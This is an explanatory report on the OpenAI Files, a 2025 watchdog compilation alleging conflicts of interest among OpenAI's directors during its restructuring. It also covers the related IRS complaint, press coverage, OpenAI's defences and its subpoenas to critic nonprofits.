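# The OpenAI Files and the alleged conflicts of interest on OpenAI's board

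## Who compiled the OpenAI Files, and from what sources

The OpenAI Files is a website and report about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025. One of its four parts concerns the directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. The groups alleged that directors had outside business interests that stood to gain from decisions the directors were overseeing, above all a decision about OpenAI's structure.

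### OpenAI's structure and board in June 2025

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not cover the cost of the computing power this turned out to need, so in 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained that an early investor could earn at most 100 times the original stake, and any profit beyond that would have flowed back to the nonprofit. An early investor who put in $10 million could therefore earn at most $1 billion.

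The nonprofit controlled this subsidiary through OpenAI GP LLC, a company it wholly owned, which managed the business under an operating agreement. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee, lawyers and advocacy groups, quoted the agreement in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The agreement puts the company's duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit's directors therefore had full management control, much more than a large shareholder has, and the attorneys general could hold them to the charity's purpose.

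In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI (2025) dropped that element on 5 May in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*. The nonprofit would now keep control and become a large shareholder, and ordinary stock would replace the capped-profit arrangement. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the switch to ordinary stock would end the profit caps. The coalition also objected that a PBC's directors need only balance the mission against other interests, and that a controlling shareholder can elect directors but does not run the company.

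Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers defended the plan to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in answer to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they wrote that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to any sale or change of mission. They also acknowledged that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made near-term structural change a condition. They said the nonprofit board had been considering the matter for a year.

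So when the OpenAI Files appeared, the restructuring was still pending, a lot of money depended on it, and nine people had it in their hands. Altman, the chief executive, was one. The lawyers' letter named the other eight as independent directors:

- Bret Taylor, the board's chair, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive and co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora
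- Larry Summers, former US Treasury Secretary and former president of Harvard
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation
- Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony
- Paul Nakasone, retired general and former head of the National Security Agency
- Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, chairman and chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners and a senior managing director at the asset manager BlackRock

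Ogunlesi had joined most recently, in January 2025. A ninth outside director, Fidji Simo of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, had just left the board. On 7 May, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI Expands Leadership with Fidji Simo* (2025) that she would become its chief executive of Applications.

The lawyers described five of the eight (Taylor, Summers, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Nakasone) only by their former positions, so readers had to look elsewhere to find out what those five owned or ran in 2025.

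### Conflicts, recusal and independence

A director has a conflict of interest when a private interest could influence a decision they make for the organisation, whether or not it does. Suppose a director owns part of a firm that sells software to OpenAI. The conflict is potential until the board votes on buying that software, when it becomes actual. Neither term implies misconduct, and boards that recruit from business routinely face such conflicts. The usual remedies are disclosure, in which the director tells the rest of the board about the interest, and recusal, in which the director withdraws from discussing or voting on the matter.

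The restructuring is hard to classify under this scheme because it was not a contract with any director's firm. An outside business could gain from it only indirectly. Lifting the profit caps would bring in more investment and OpenAI would grow, which might help companies that sell to it or build on its products. The vote on the restructuring involved an actual conflict if that link is close enough to count, but a potential one at most if an actual conflict requires a direct payment or contract.

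The meaning of "independent" is also disputed. An independent director is considered free of ties that could compromise their judgment, and the dispute is over which ties count. According to the summary of findings from the OpenAI Files, which a forum user reposted as *Major Areas of Concern*, OpenAI treats directors as independent if they hold no OpenAI equity. That test doesn't cover stakes in OpenAI's suppliers or customers, which the two watchdog groups thought should also count.

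### The two groups

Tyler Johnston, executive director of the Midas Project, led the work on the OpenAI Files. The Midas Project is a small nonprofit, started in early 2024, that monitors AI companies. It depends on public donations, and most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers. The group describes itself as pro-technology. Much of its work is checking whether companies keep their promises, including the safety pledges that sixteen technology organisations made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. When it finds a company backtracking, it tries to mobilise employees, customers and allied organisations until the company changes course. More than 10,000 people signed an open letter it helped organise on OpenAI's restructuring.

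The Tech Oversight Project, which announced the report from Washington, lobbies for antitrust action against large technology companies and for tighter regulation of them. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, urged lawmakers to be as wary of OpenAI as they had learned to be of the rest of Big Tech.

Both groups had a position on the restructuring before they published, and neither hid it. They were more concerned to show that no rival of OpenAI was behind them. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs the competing company xAI, was suing OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI had accused its critics of serving his commercial interests. In a notice on the website of *The OpenAI Files* (2025), the groups declared that they had "complete editorial independence" and had received no funding, editorial direction or help of any kind from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor.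 Microsoft, though listed as a competitor, was also OpenAI's largest investor. The notice covers only competitors, and the groups did not list their donors beside it.

### A year of collecting

Johnston had been gathering public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month turning it into a report, Field wrote in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, which the technology news site The Verge published the day the report came out. The report was an interactive website with over 10,000 words, equivalent to more than 50 pages. Johnston and his colleagues worked from corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports. According to the Tech Oversight Project, they used more than 200 sources.

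The OpenAI Files groups its material into four areas of concern: the restructuring, Altman's integrity as chief executive, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. It also proposes reforms, including that OpenAI should vet its leaders carefully for conflicts.

Very little of this was new, and the groups did not claim it was. Nolan (2025) observed in Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news outlets had already published much of the information over the years. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* could easily have given readers a different impression, since it described the site as a compilation of "internal documents". The Tech Oversight Project advertised testimonies from dozens of former employees. The insiders' remarks on the home page, at least, come from public sources. The groups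 quoted Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, from an article in The Atlantic, and took Jan Leike's complaint about safety culture from his own post on X.

The OpenAI Files relies on published sources, which readers can check, but it also inherits any mistakes in the original reporting. Several of its 200 sources may trace back to the same event or disgruntled insider, so they shouldn't be counted as 200 separate observations.

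Some of the material was inference. Field noted that the charts included the groups' "best guess" at OpenAI's corporate structure and at Altman's investment portfolio. The groups had little choice but to guess at the structure, because the operating agreement that governed the subsidiary was not public. Even a careful guess is a different kind of evidence from a filing or a contract, and this matters most in the part on conflicts of interest, where the argument depends on who owns what.

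Johnston played down the argumentative side of the work. He told The Verge, "We're in an archival project here," and said that the groups were giving readers information and leaving the conclusions to them. But the same day, in the press release that announced the report, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Haworth said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and "engaged in self-dealing" (used his position to benefit himself), and that OpenAI was putting lives at risk.

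Johnston was an advocate as well as a researcher, and warned in the press release that the restructuring might deprive everyone of a share of the future to which they had been entitled. On the website, the groups called the restructuring "the final unmasking" of a company that could no longer keep up its founding myth, and their own summary includes the finding that Altman lied to board members. The OpenAI Files are probably best described as an archive compiled to support an argument. On the directors, though, the press release was milder than Haworth's quotation suggests. It referred to board members with "significant potential conflicts of interest" and accused only Altman of self-dealing.

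### What public records can establish

Public records are often enough to show a director's outside ties without leaked documents, and sometimes OpenAI supplied the evidence itself. *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced the company's newest director and listed his posts at Global Infrastructure Partners and BlackRock, along with his seats on the boards of BlackRock and three other companies. Company announcements and press reports can also often show that a director's firm does business with OpenAI, and occasionally how much the director's stake is worth.

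A director's outside interest amounts to a mishandled conflict only if two other conditions are met. The board's decision has to affect the value of that interest, which is more a matter of argument than of record. The director also has to have taken part in the decision without the normal safeguards. Outsiders can rarely see whether that happened, because directors' disclosures and recusals are recorded in minutes and forms that a nonprofit board has no general duty to publish.

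The OpenAI Files found that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the restructuring decision. Directors may have recused themselves without an announcement, and there is some evidence that OpenAI did not announce such things. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer on the nonprofit board for less than a year, until July 2024. In a footnote to a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers said that this observer had sat out any part of a meeting that could create a conflict. The letter had not been reported until a freelance journalist published it in his Substack newsletter, under the title *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The footnote concerns an observer and has no bearing on what the directors did about the restructuring, but it does show that someone could step out of OpenAI's board meetings without the public hearing of it until long afterwards.

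The same lack of information weakens OpenAI's side. The lawyers wrote that the board had adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in the months after November 2023, when the previous board removed Altman and then reinstated him. They did not give the policy's terms in the letter or say whether any director had ever had to use it. As late as May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about an investigation into potential conflicts of interest. Its main concerns were audit and conflict procedures.

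The eventual vote doesn't help much either. *Our structure*, a page OpenAI updated after completing the restructuring in October 2025, reports that the board approved the terms unanimously. That rules out a recorded vote against, but a member could still have sat out the vote, and the page does not mention whether anyone declared an interest beforehand.

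## What the report alleged about each director

The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project reported three main findings on conflicts of interest: OpenAI's equity-based test of directors' independence overlooked their stakes in its partner companies, Altman had played down his own financial interest, and OpenAI had announced no recusals from the restructuring decision.

The OpenAI Files alleged that directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi and Altman had conflicts of interest. About three weeks later, the Midas Project repeated many of the allegations in a complaint to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Press coverage of the complaint gives more detail on some of the alleged conflicts.

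### The objection to the equity test

OpenAI had some reason to single out equity, since its investors would gain directly if the profit caps were removed. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, used an economist's assumptions about the value of AGI to arrive at a figure of $30.9 trillion for OpenAI. With the caps in place, Microsoft would get less than one percent of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. The caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, but Lovely doubted anyone would use political capital to remove them unless investors saw a real chance of reaching them.

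The groups objected that a director can profit from OpenAI without owning any of it. As Fortune (2023) explained, US securities regulations require listed companies to tell shareholders about significant transactions with another firm in which a director is involved. This applies even if the director owns no shares in the listed company. OpenAI was not listed and had no such duty, but its test of independence was narrow by comparison.

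The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman had resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that use OpenAI's technology. He had also founded an AI company, Inflection AI. Taylor and D'Angelo had closer ties, since they ran companies that used OpenAI's technology, but they stayed on the board. Hoffman's resignation shows that at least one director thought this kind of tie was hard to combine with the job, though he left by choice and OpenAI's rules may not have required it.

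The equity test does not prove that anyone's conflict went unmanaged, because a board can count a director as independent and still ask him to leave the room when it discusses his company. The groups allowed for this by describing the conflicts as "seemingly unaddressed".

### Bret Taylor and Sierra

Taylor chaired the board and was chief executive of Sierra, a startup that builds AI chatbots for businesses. He founded it with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, and launched it in February 2024, about three months after he joined OpenAI's board. Fortune (2024) reported that Sierra had by then raised $110 million from the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Benchmark.

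The alleged conflict is that Sierra depends on OpenAI for part of what it sells. Singh (2025) reports in *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman's Alleged Tax Law Violations* that the Midas Project told the IRS that Sierra resells OpenAI's models to business clients. "Resells" may oversimplify the arrangement, because Sierra sells chatbots that use the models as a component. Either way, Sierra benefits if OpenAI's models improve or get cheaper.

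Taylor could gain from OpenAI's decisions about what to charge for its models, who gets early access to new ones and whether to sell business chatbots itself, because they all affect Sierra. Even if the board never votes on these decisions, Taylor, as its chair, may learn of OpenAI's plans before Sierra's competitors do. He had promised in 2024 to recuse himself where the two companies' interests overlapped.

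The Midas Project put Sierra's value at $4.5 billion, according to *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025). The article, from the cryptocurrency news site The Shib Daily, paraphrased the group's posts on X. The figure is for the whole company, so Taylor's own gain would depend on how much of it he owned.

### Adam D'Angelo and Quora

D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat through the upheaval of November 2023. His company, Quora, runs Poe, which gives users access to chatbots built on various companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. This makes Quora an OpenAI customer, and Singh listed it as one when describing the complaint.

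D'Angelo's potential gain resembles Taylor's, since Poe is more useful if OpenAI's models are good and costs Quora less to run if they are cheap. But Poe also offers other developers' models, so Quora depends less on any one supplier. Poe also competes with OpenAI for users, because anyone who wants only OpenAI's models can go straight to ChatGPT. D'Angelo could therefore have private reasons to want OpenAI's models to be cheap and ChatGPT to grow slowly. Both are conflicts of interest, though the groups' case was about directors who gain from OpenAI's success.

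### Adebayo Ogunlesi and Global Infrastructure Partners

Ogunlesi's alleged conflict comes from his background running Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an investment firm that owns infrastructure, including data centres. BlackRock had recently bought GIP for $12 billion when OpenAI appointed him in January 2025. OpenAI's announcement gave the same background, his knowledge of infrastructure and finance, as the reason for appointing him.

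As OpenAI grows, it needs more computing power and therefore more data centres, which makes existing ones more valuable, and GIP owns some of them. The Shib Daily reported that the Midas Project, in its posts about the complaint, put Ogunlesi's stakes in data centres and AI infrastructure in the billions. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it means his own money or assets his firm manages for others. After the sale, GIP's profits would go first to BlackRock and the investors in GIP's funds, and Ogunlesi would gain through his pay and holdings.

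OpenAI and partner companies announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres, in the same month that Ogunlesi joined the board. Neither Singh nor Lovely mentions a stake in Stargate or a contract between GIP and OpenAI. In their accounts, the allegation is about the data centre market as a whole.

According to the OpenAI Files, as quoted by Lovely, Taylor's, Ogunlesi's and D'Angelo's companies "are customers of OpenAI or stand to benefit from OpenAI's commercial activity". Sierra and Quora are customers, but the second category is much broader and includes thousands of companies, from chipmakers to electricity suppliers.

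### Sam Altman's investments

The groups complained that Altman had given the impression of having no financial interest at all, though they did not dispute that he lacked direct equity in OpenAI. Aqel (2025) recounted in *Can OpenAI Still Be Trusted?* that Altman told the Senate under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI, later acknowledged that he had held an interest through a Sequoia fund, and sold it. Sequoia was also an early investor in Taylor's Sierra, and it could profit from removing the caps because it had money in OpenAI. This gave Taylor himself no share in OpenAI.

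Altman's larger interest lay in other companies. The groups wrote that much of his fortune, which they put at $1.6 billion, was spread across investments in OpenAI's partners. They included six companies in their best guess at his portfolio:

- Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion
- Retro Biosciences, a biotechnology startup
- Reddit, the online forum
- Stripe, which processes payments
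- Rewind AI, an AI startup
- Rain AI, a chipmaker

Field reported that all six had business that overlapped with OpenAI's, ranging from partnerships and supply arrangements to potential acquisition talks. These overlaps create different risks. If OpenAI buys something from a company that Altman part-owns, or acquires the company outright, he gains from a high price and OpenAI loses. A partnership may benefit both sides, but OpenAI may have passed over a better partner. Potential talks are the weakest evidence, since they may come to nothing.

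Altman had been a shareholder in Helion since 2014, and in January 2025 he joined a funding round that valued the company at $5.4 billion. If a contract to supply OpenAI with electricity raised that value by a tenth, Helion's owners would together gain $540 million. The Midas Project claimed that Altman's investments in OpenAI's partners could bring him hundreds of millions of dollars.

As chief executive, Altman was also better placed than any outside director to influence OpenAI's choice of partners. The concern predated the report. In its May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee cited news reports that the previous board had asked him to step down partly because it knew so little about his personal investments.

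### The other five directors

The OpenAI Files documented potential conflicts for three of the eight independent directors, by Lovely's count. The groups alleged nothing against the other five, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman and Summers. These directors may have had outside interests that the groups missed or thought too minor to list. Lovely added that Simo had also been on the board while it pursued the restructuring, before she took a job at OpenAI.

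Including Altman, the allegations covered four of the nine directors. This makes the finding on recusals more significant. If all four had recused themselves from the restructuring decision, a majority of five would have remained to make it, so OpenAI would have had a weak case for arguing that too few directors were left.

### What removing the profit caps would do for an outside business

These ties matter to the restructuring only if removing the profit caps changes what the outside businesses are worth. It could do that only through the extra money that investors would put into OpenAI.

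Some of that money had a price tag. The Japanese investment group SoftBank had recently invested $30 billion in OpenAI, with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. Suppose the restructuring secures that $10 billion and OpenAI spends $6 billion of it on computing power. (All the figures from here on are invented, to show how the effect works.)

A data-centre owner that wins 5% of this spending takes in an extra $300 million. Even an owner that never deals with OpenAI may gain. New data centres take time to build, so if OpenAI rents much of the available space, other tenants have to pay more for the rest. This benefits owners unless the industry has already built too many data centres.

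A customer that pays OpenAI $20 million a year for its models would save $2 million a year if the new investment let OpenAI cut prices by a tenth. The customer's competitors would get the same discount, and competition would force all of them to pass some of it on. If the customer kept half, its yearly profit would rise by $1 million, and at ten times yearly profit it would be worth $10 million more. But investors with no limit on their returns may press OpenAI to earn more. If OpenAI raised prices by a tenth instead, and the customer had to absorb half the increase, the customer would be worth $10 million less. OpenAI might also spend the investment on a product that competes with the customer's.

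Ogunlesi's firm has a looser connection to OpenAI than Taylor's and D'Angelo's companies do, but its gain from the restructuring is more predictable. Those companies deal with OpenAI directly, but it is hard to tell whether removing the profit caps would help or hurt them. Taylor's and D'Angelo's conflicts look more serious for routine matters such as pricing and access than for the restructuring, which is the decision the groups emphasised.

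### How direct the ties were

The Midas Project argued in its complaint that Altman might receive equity in the restructured company. This was the most direct of the alleged interests, because it depended on the restructuring itself and not on a chain of suppliers and customers. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so a one percent stake would have been worth $3 billion, almost twice the fortune that the groups attributed to him. However, OpenAI had said that it had made no decision about equity for its leaders.

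The next most direct alleged conflicts involve Sierra and Quora. Both companies did business with OpenAI, and each was run by an OpenAI director who owed a duty to his own company as well as to the nonprofit. Altman's alleged conflicts, through his holdings in OpenAI's suppliers and partners, are about as direct. He could profit from a deal without running those companies, and he had more say over OpenAI's side of it than the other two directors had. But the evidence for his holdings is weaker because the groups had to reconstruct his portfolio.

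Ogunlesi's tie is the least direct, because it depends on OpenAI's effect on an entire market. A rule strict enough to exclude him from the decision would also exclude most people who invest in AI infrastructure, and probably many who own a lot of technology stock. The groups could reply that few of those people sit on the board of a charity whose spending moves the market.

### The complaint to the tax authority

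The Midas Project filed its complaint on 10 July 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and Singh quoted the IRS rule that such organisations "must not be organized or operated for the benefit of private interests". The group argued that the directors' outside interests might breach this rule. The complaint went further than the OpenAI Files, which Aqel had read as accusing the company of breaking trust but not laws.

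The argument was strongest against Altman. He was chief executive of the business and a director of the nonprofit that controlled it, so he was on both sides of a negotiation that could earn him billions of dollars at the charity's expense. The rule is harder to apply to the others. A charity may sell to a director's company on fair terms, and the complaint, as Singh and The Shib Daily described it, did not allege that Sierra or Quora paid less than other customers. If a charity's growth helps all data-centre owners, that alone does not mean the charity operates for the benefit of one of them.

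The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI was about to abandon safeguards it had once promised the IRS, including the nonprofit's managerial control, the priority of the mission over profit, and the management of conflicts of interest, The Shib Daily reported. If OpenAI made those promises to obtain its tax status, this may be the more serious charge, since the IRS could compare the promises with the new structure without working out what each director stood to gain.

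The group also made an allegation largely unrelated to the directors, that OpenAI used charitable grants to subsidise its own business, often by giving recipients credits for its models instead of money. One example was NextGenAI, a $50 million programme of research grants to hospitals and universities, which the group said required recipients to use OpenAI's tools.

Singh's article reports only that the Midas Project had complained to the IRS, although the headline describes OpenAI as facing "IRS scrutiny". A complaint does not oblige the IRS to investigate. OpenAI replied briefly that Altman held no direct equity.

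### What the groups wanted done

Besides asking OpenAI to vet its leaders for conflicts, the two groups wanted it to create strong oversight mechanisms, investigate Altman again, keep the profit caps, and keep putting its mission first. In a passage that Nolan quoted, they argued that if OpenAI really is a few years from automating most human labour, as it forecasts, it must meet "exceptionally high standards" of governance and leadership.

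Keeping the caps would have been the simplest way to deal with the conflict over the restructuring, because the directors would have had no decision to profit from. But it would also have risked the investment OpenAI said it needed, and it would have done nothing about the everyday dealings between OpenAI and its directors' companies.

Vetting would address those dealings only if OpenAI repeated it. Taylor launched Sierra after he joined the board, and BlackRock's purchase of GIP shows how quickly a director's interests can change. The groups' finding on recusals suggests an easier remedy that would have suited all four cases. OpenAI could have published each director's outside interests and announced which directors were recused from each decision.

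## How OpenAI, the press and commentators responded

OpenAI declined to comment on the OpenAI Files when Field covered them for The Verge on the day they came out, and it did not reply to Nolan, who wrote about them for Fortune two days later. It seems not to have answered the allegations about its directors since. Its reply to the tax complaint in July dealt only with Altman's lack of direct equity. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote on X to defend a subpoena that OpenAI had sent the Midas Project, but he did not discuss the directors.

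OpenAI's silence isn't a sign that the groups were right, because a company with a lawsuit under way and two attorneys general reviewing its plans has reason to keep quiet either way. But the silence left the guesswork in the report, such as the list of Altman's investments, unconfirmed and uncorrected.

### What the press picked up

Reporters wrote little about the directors other than Altman. Field wrote that a prominent theme of the report was that executives and board members could gain from OpenAI's success, but she listed only Altman's holdings. Nolan wrote that much of the report was about OpenAI's leaders, particularly Altman, and a large part of her article covered former colleagues' opinions of him. Besides Murati, Sutskever and Leike, she cited Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, they described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting"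 and "psychological abuse". The conflicting interests Nolan mentioned were those of the nonprofit board and the for-profit arm, not any director's private business. The Decoder ran a short notice that mentioned no director's role except Altman's.

The groups had encouraged this emphasis. In its press release, the Tech Oversight Project listed board members' potential conflicts last, after restrictive nondisclosure agreements, broken safety commitments and rushed product launches. Altman was the only director the release named. He was also much easier to write about, because most readers had heard of him, whereas a reporter would need several paragraphs to explain how Ogunlesi might profit from rising demand for data centres.

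Filonov, writing for the financial news site Oninvest, was an exception and gave the board's conflicts their own section. He also compared the groups' $1.6 billion estimate of Altman's fortune with Forbes's estimate of $1.8 billion on 20 June 2025. The similarity makes the groups' total look reasonable but doesn't confirm which companies he had invested in.

Nolan's point that news outlets had already published much of the material also applies to the material on the directors. A Fortune reporter had questioned Taylor about Sierra sixteen months earlier. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, an essay about the board that fired Altman in 2023, Loeber had counted D'Angelo's work on Poe as a significant conflict of interest, noting that D'Angelo appeared to spend all his time on it. The groups contributed by collecting these ties and connecting them to the restructuring. Neither Field nor Nolan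 examined whether that connection was valid for any of the outside directors.

### Taylor's promise to recuse himself

OpenAI's best defence has to come from statements that it and its directors made for other purposes before the report appeared. Taylor's remarks about Sierra are the most specific. Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*, asked whether Taylor could chair OpenAI's board while running Sierra, another AI company, given that Hoffman had left the board to avoid the appearance of a similar conflict of interest.

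Taylor saw no inherent conflict. He told Robison that his job at OpenAI was "governance" and had little to do with day-to-day operations. He did not think Sierra competed directly with OpenAI, because it made a product for businesses and was not trying to build AGI. He said that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI, but also of several other companies, and that he could recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap" between Sierra and OpenAI.

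Recusal would deal well with some of the alleged conflict. If OpenAI's board had to vote on a contract with Sierra, the overlap would be obvious and Taylor would know to leave the room. Sierra also has other suppliers, so it depends less on OpenAI than the allegation might suggest.

Taylor's distinction between governance and operations helps him on matters such as pricing, which managers usually decide. It helps him less on the restructuring, because restructuring a company is governance, the job he was keeping. By overlap he also seems to have meant competing products, while the groups were worried that Sierra would gain from OpenAI's growth. He could therefore vote on the restructuring and keep his promise as he understood it, but not as the groups did. He had made the promise in an interview, without saying who would decide when the two companies' interests overlapped. If that was left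 to him, the safeguard depended on the judgment of the person with the conflict.

Robison added that Taylor was already well into preparing Sierra's launch when he joined OpenAI's board in November 2023. The board therefore had a chance to agree terms with him before he took the chair, but it is not known whether it did.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. It also adopted new governance guidelines, created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and added board committees, including one on its mission and strategy. The board chair's company, Sierra, had launched less than a month earlier, which gave the directors a good case for testing the stronger policy.

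OpenAI mentioned the policy in one line of the announcement and did not publish the text, so readers could not tell whether a stake in a customer or a market-wide interest like Ogunlesi's counted as a conflict. If the policy required directors to declare stakes in OpenAI's customers and suppliers, and to recuse themselves from decisions affecting those companies, it would answer a large part of the groups' case.

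The policy came with the results of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people about Altman's removal. WilmerHale concluded that the previous board had lost trust in Altman, that it had not removed him over concerns about OpenAI's finances, and that his conduct did not mandate his removal. But the firm's task was to review the events of November 2023, and OpenAI's published summary does not mention Altman's outside investments.

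The House Oversight Committee, relying on press reports, wrote in 2026 that OpenAI's new board had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts of interest among directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI had not disclosed the details. An audit committee is a reasonable way to handle a chief executive with many investments, because directors without a stake can review each deal before he signs it. Whether the audit committee ever stopped or changed one of Altman's deals is not public.

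### The letter to California's attorney general

A month before the report, OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition to Bonta, calling the board "majority independent" and saying that the restructuring plan resulted from careful consideration. The board could have an independent majority even if the groups were right about all four directors they named.

The lawyers also argued that a charity does not break the tax rules just because its work makes money for employees and investors. They cited the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. That company earns revenue and has made deals with Google and Yahoo. The comparison is a fair answer to the objection that a charity can't own a profitable business, but it has little bearing on the alleged conflicts of Taylor and D'Angelo, whose companies did not belong to the charity.

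Elsewhere in the letter, the lawyers wrote that in 2019, before the nonprofit transferred assets to its new subsidiary, the board obtained an independent valuation and received a stake worth the same amount. They also said that OpenAI had negotiated its agreements with Microsoft "at arm's length", meaning as unconnected parties would. For OpenAI's deals with companies Altman partly owned, an independent valuation and a negotiator with no stake would largely answer the allegations about him, since they would show that OpenAI had not overpaid. The lawyers gave no such assurance about deals with directors' companies, though the petition may not have given them reason to.

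OpenAI's later reply to the tax complaint covered even less. It did not address Altman's investments in OpenAI's partners, and it did not concern Taylor, D'Angelo or Ogunlesi.

### The case for directors with outside ties

A more general defence, which doesn't depend on these documents, is that AI is a small industry, and people who know enough about it to supervise OpenAI have usually worked or invested in it. A board that excluded them might have no conflicts of interest but be unable to tell when the chief executive was making a mistake.

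When OpenAI appointed Ogunlesi, he said that investment in infrastructure would be "key to unlocking AI's full potential". The statement served his firm's commercial interest, but it may well also have been true. OpenAI would want his advice most when it was planning data centres, which is also when his private interest would be greatest. If he recused himself fully, the board would lose the knowledge it had appointed him for. As a compromise, a director in his position could declare the interest, answer the other directors' questions, and leave before they debate and vote.

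Outside posts were also normal on this board. When OpenAI announced three new directors in March 2024, it disclosed that Desmond-Hellmann sat on Pfizer's board, Seligman sat on the boards of Paramount Global and two other companies, and Simo ran Instacart and sat on Shopify's board. A ban on all outside business ties would have excluded most of the people OpenAI wanted.

But the groups did not object to outside posts as such, and OpenAI had filled five of its nine seats with people they did not complain about. The shortage of suitable people explains why some directors had these ties, and perhaps why OpenAI accepted them. But it also makes disclosure and recusal more important, because an organisation that chooses directors for their industry connections will often need those safeguards.

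### The subpoena to the Midas Project

On 19 August 2025 a man came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with legal papers from OpenAI. Johnston was away and received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one addressed to him and one to the Midas Project. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that OpenAI issued them as part of its lawsuit with Musk. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside the case.

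OpenAI asked whether Musk was behind the Midas Project. It also asked for a list of all the group's funders, with the date and amount of each contribution, and for every document and message the group had about OpenAI's governance or structure. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner organisation the group had talked to about the restructuring. In a later interview that Futurism quoted, he said OpenAI had also wanted to know what the group had said to those former employees.

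That could have exposed people who had spoken to him in confidence. The groups built the report from published sources, but Field wrote that they also drew on confidential conversations with former employees and others close to OpenAI.

Kwon explained OpenAI's reasons in posts on X, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. On the sweeping requests, Kwon said lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate what the other side will hand over.

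Johnston denied that Musk had funded the group, and wrote that if OpenAI had asked only that, he would have answered "man I wish". He told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the Midas Project's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 for 2024. An income that small makes large-scale funding from Musk unlikely that year, but the total does not identify donors, and the filing does not cover 2025, when the group published the report. OpenAI has not produced evidence of any such funding.

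### Was it retaliation?

According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later collaborated on the Not For Private Gain letter, compared four of them, including the Midas Project. All four had campaigned against the restructuring, but only the policy group Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. As examples of the Midas Project's campaigning, Page cited the OpenAI Files website and the open letter. He thought OpenAI was either fishing for information or deliberately intimidating its critics.

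The list of recipients is consistent with both Kwon's explanation and Page's, since Kwon said that OpenAI had suspected these groups of links to Musk because they opposed the restructuring. The list also does not show that the report in particular prompted the subpoena to The Midas Project. The Tech Oversight Project had published the report too, but had not reported receiving a subpoena when Field wrote in October. The Midas Project had also organised the open letter, and had filed the tax complaint less than six weeks before its subpoena arrived. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quoted Johnston's suggestion that OpenAI may instead have wanted to bury the group in paperwork while the attorneys general were deciding on the restructuring.

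The breadth of the requests counts more heavily against OpenAI. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how any funding from Musk to the nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit. In August, after seeing how much evidence OpenAI was asking for, a judge in the case said the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to let the company seek some of it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

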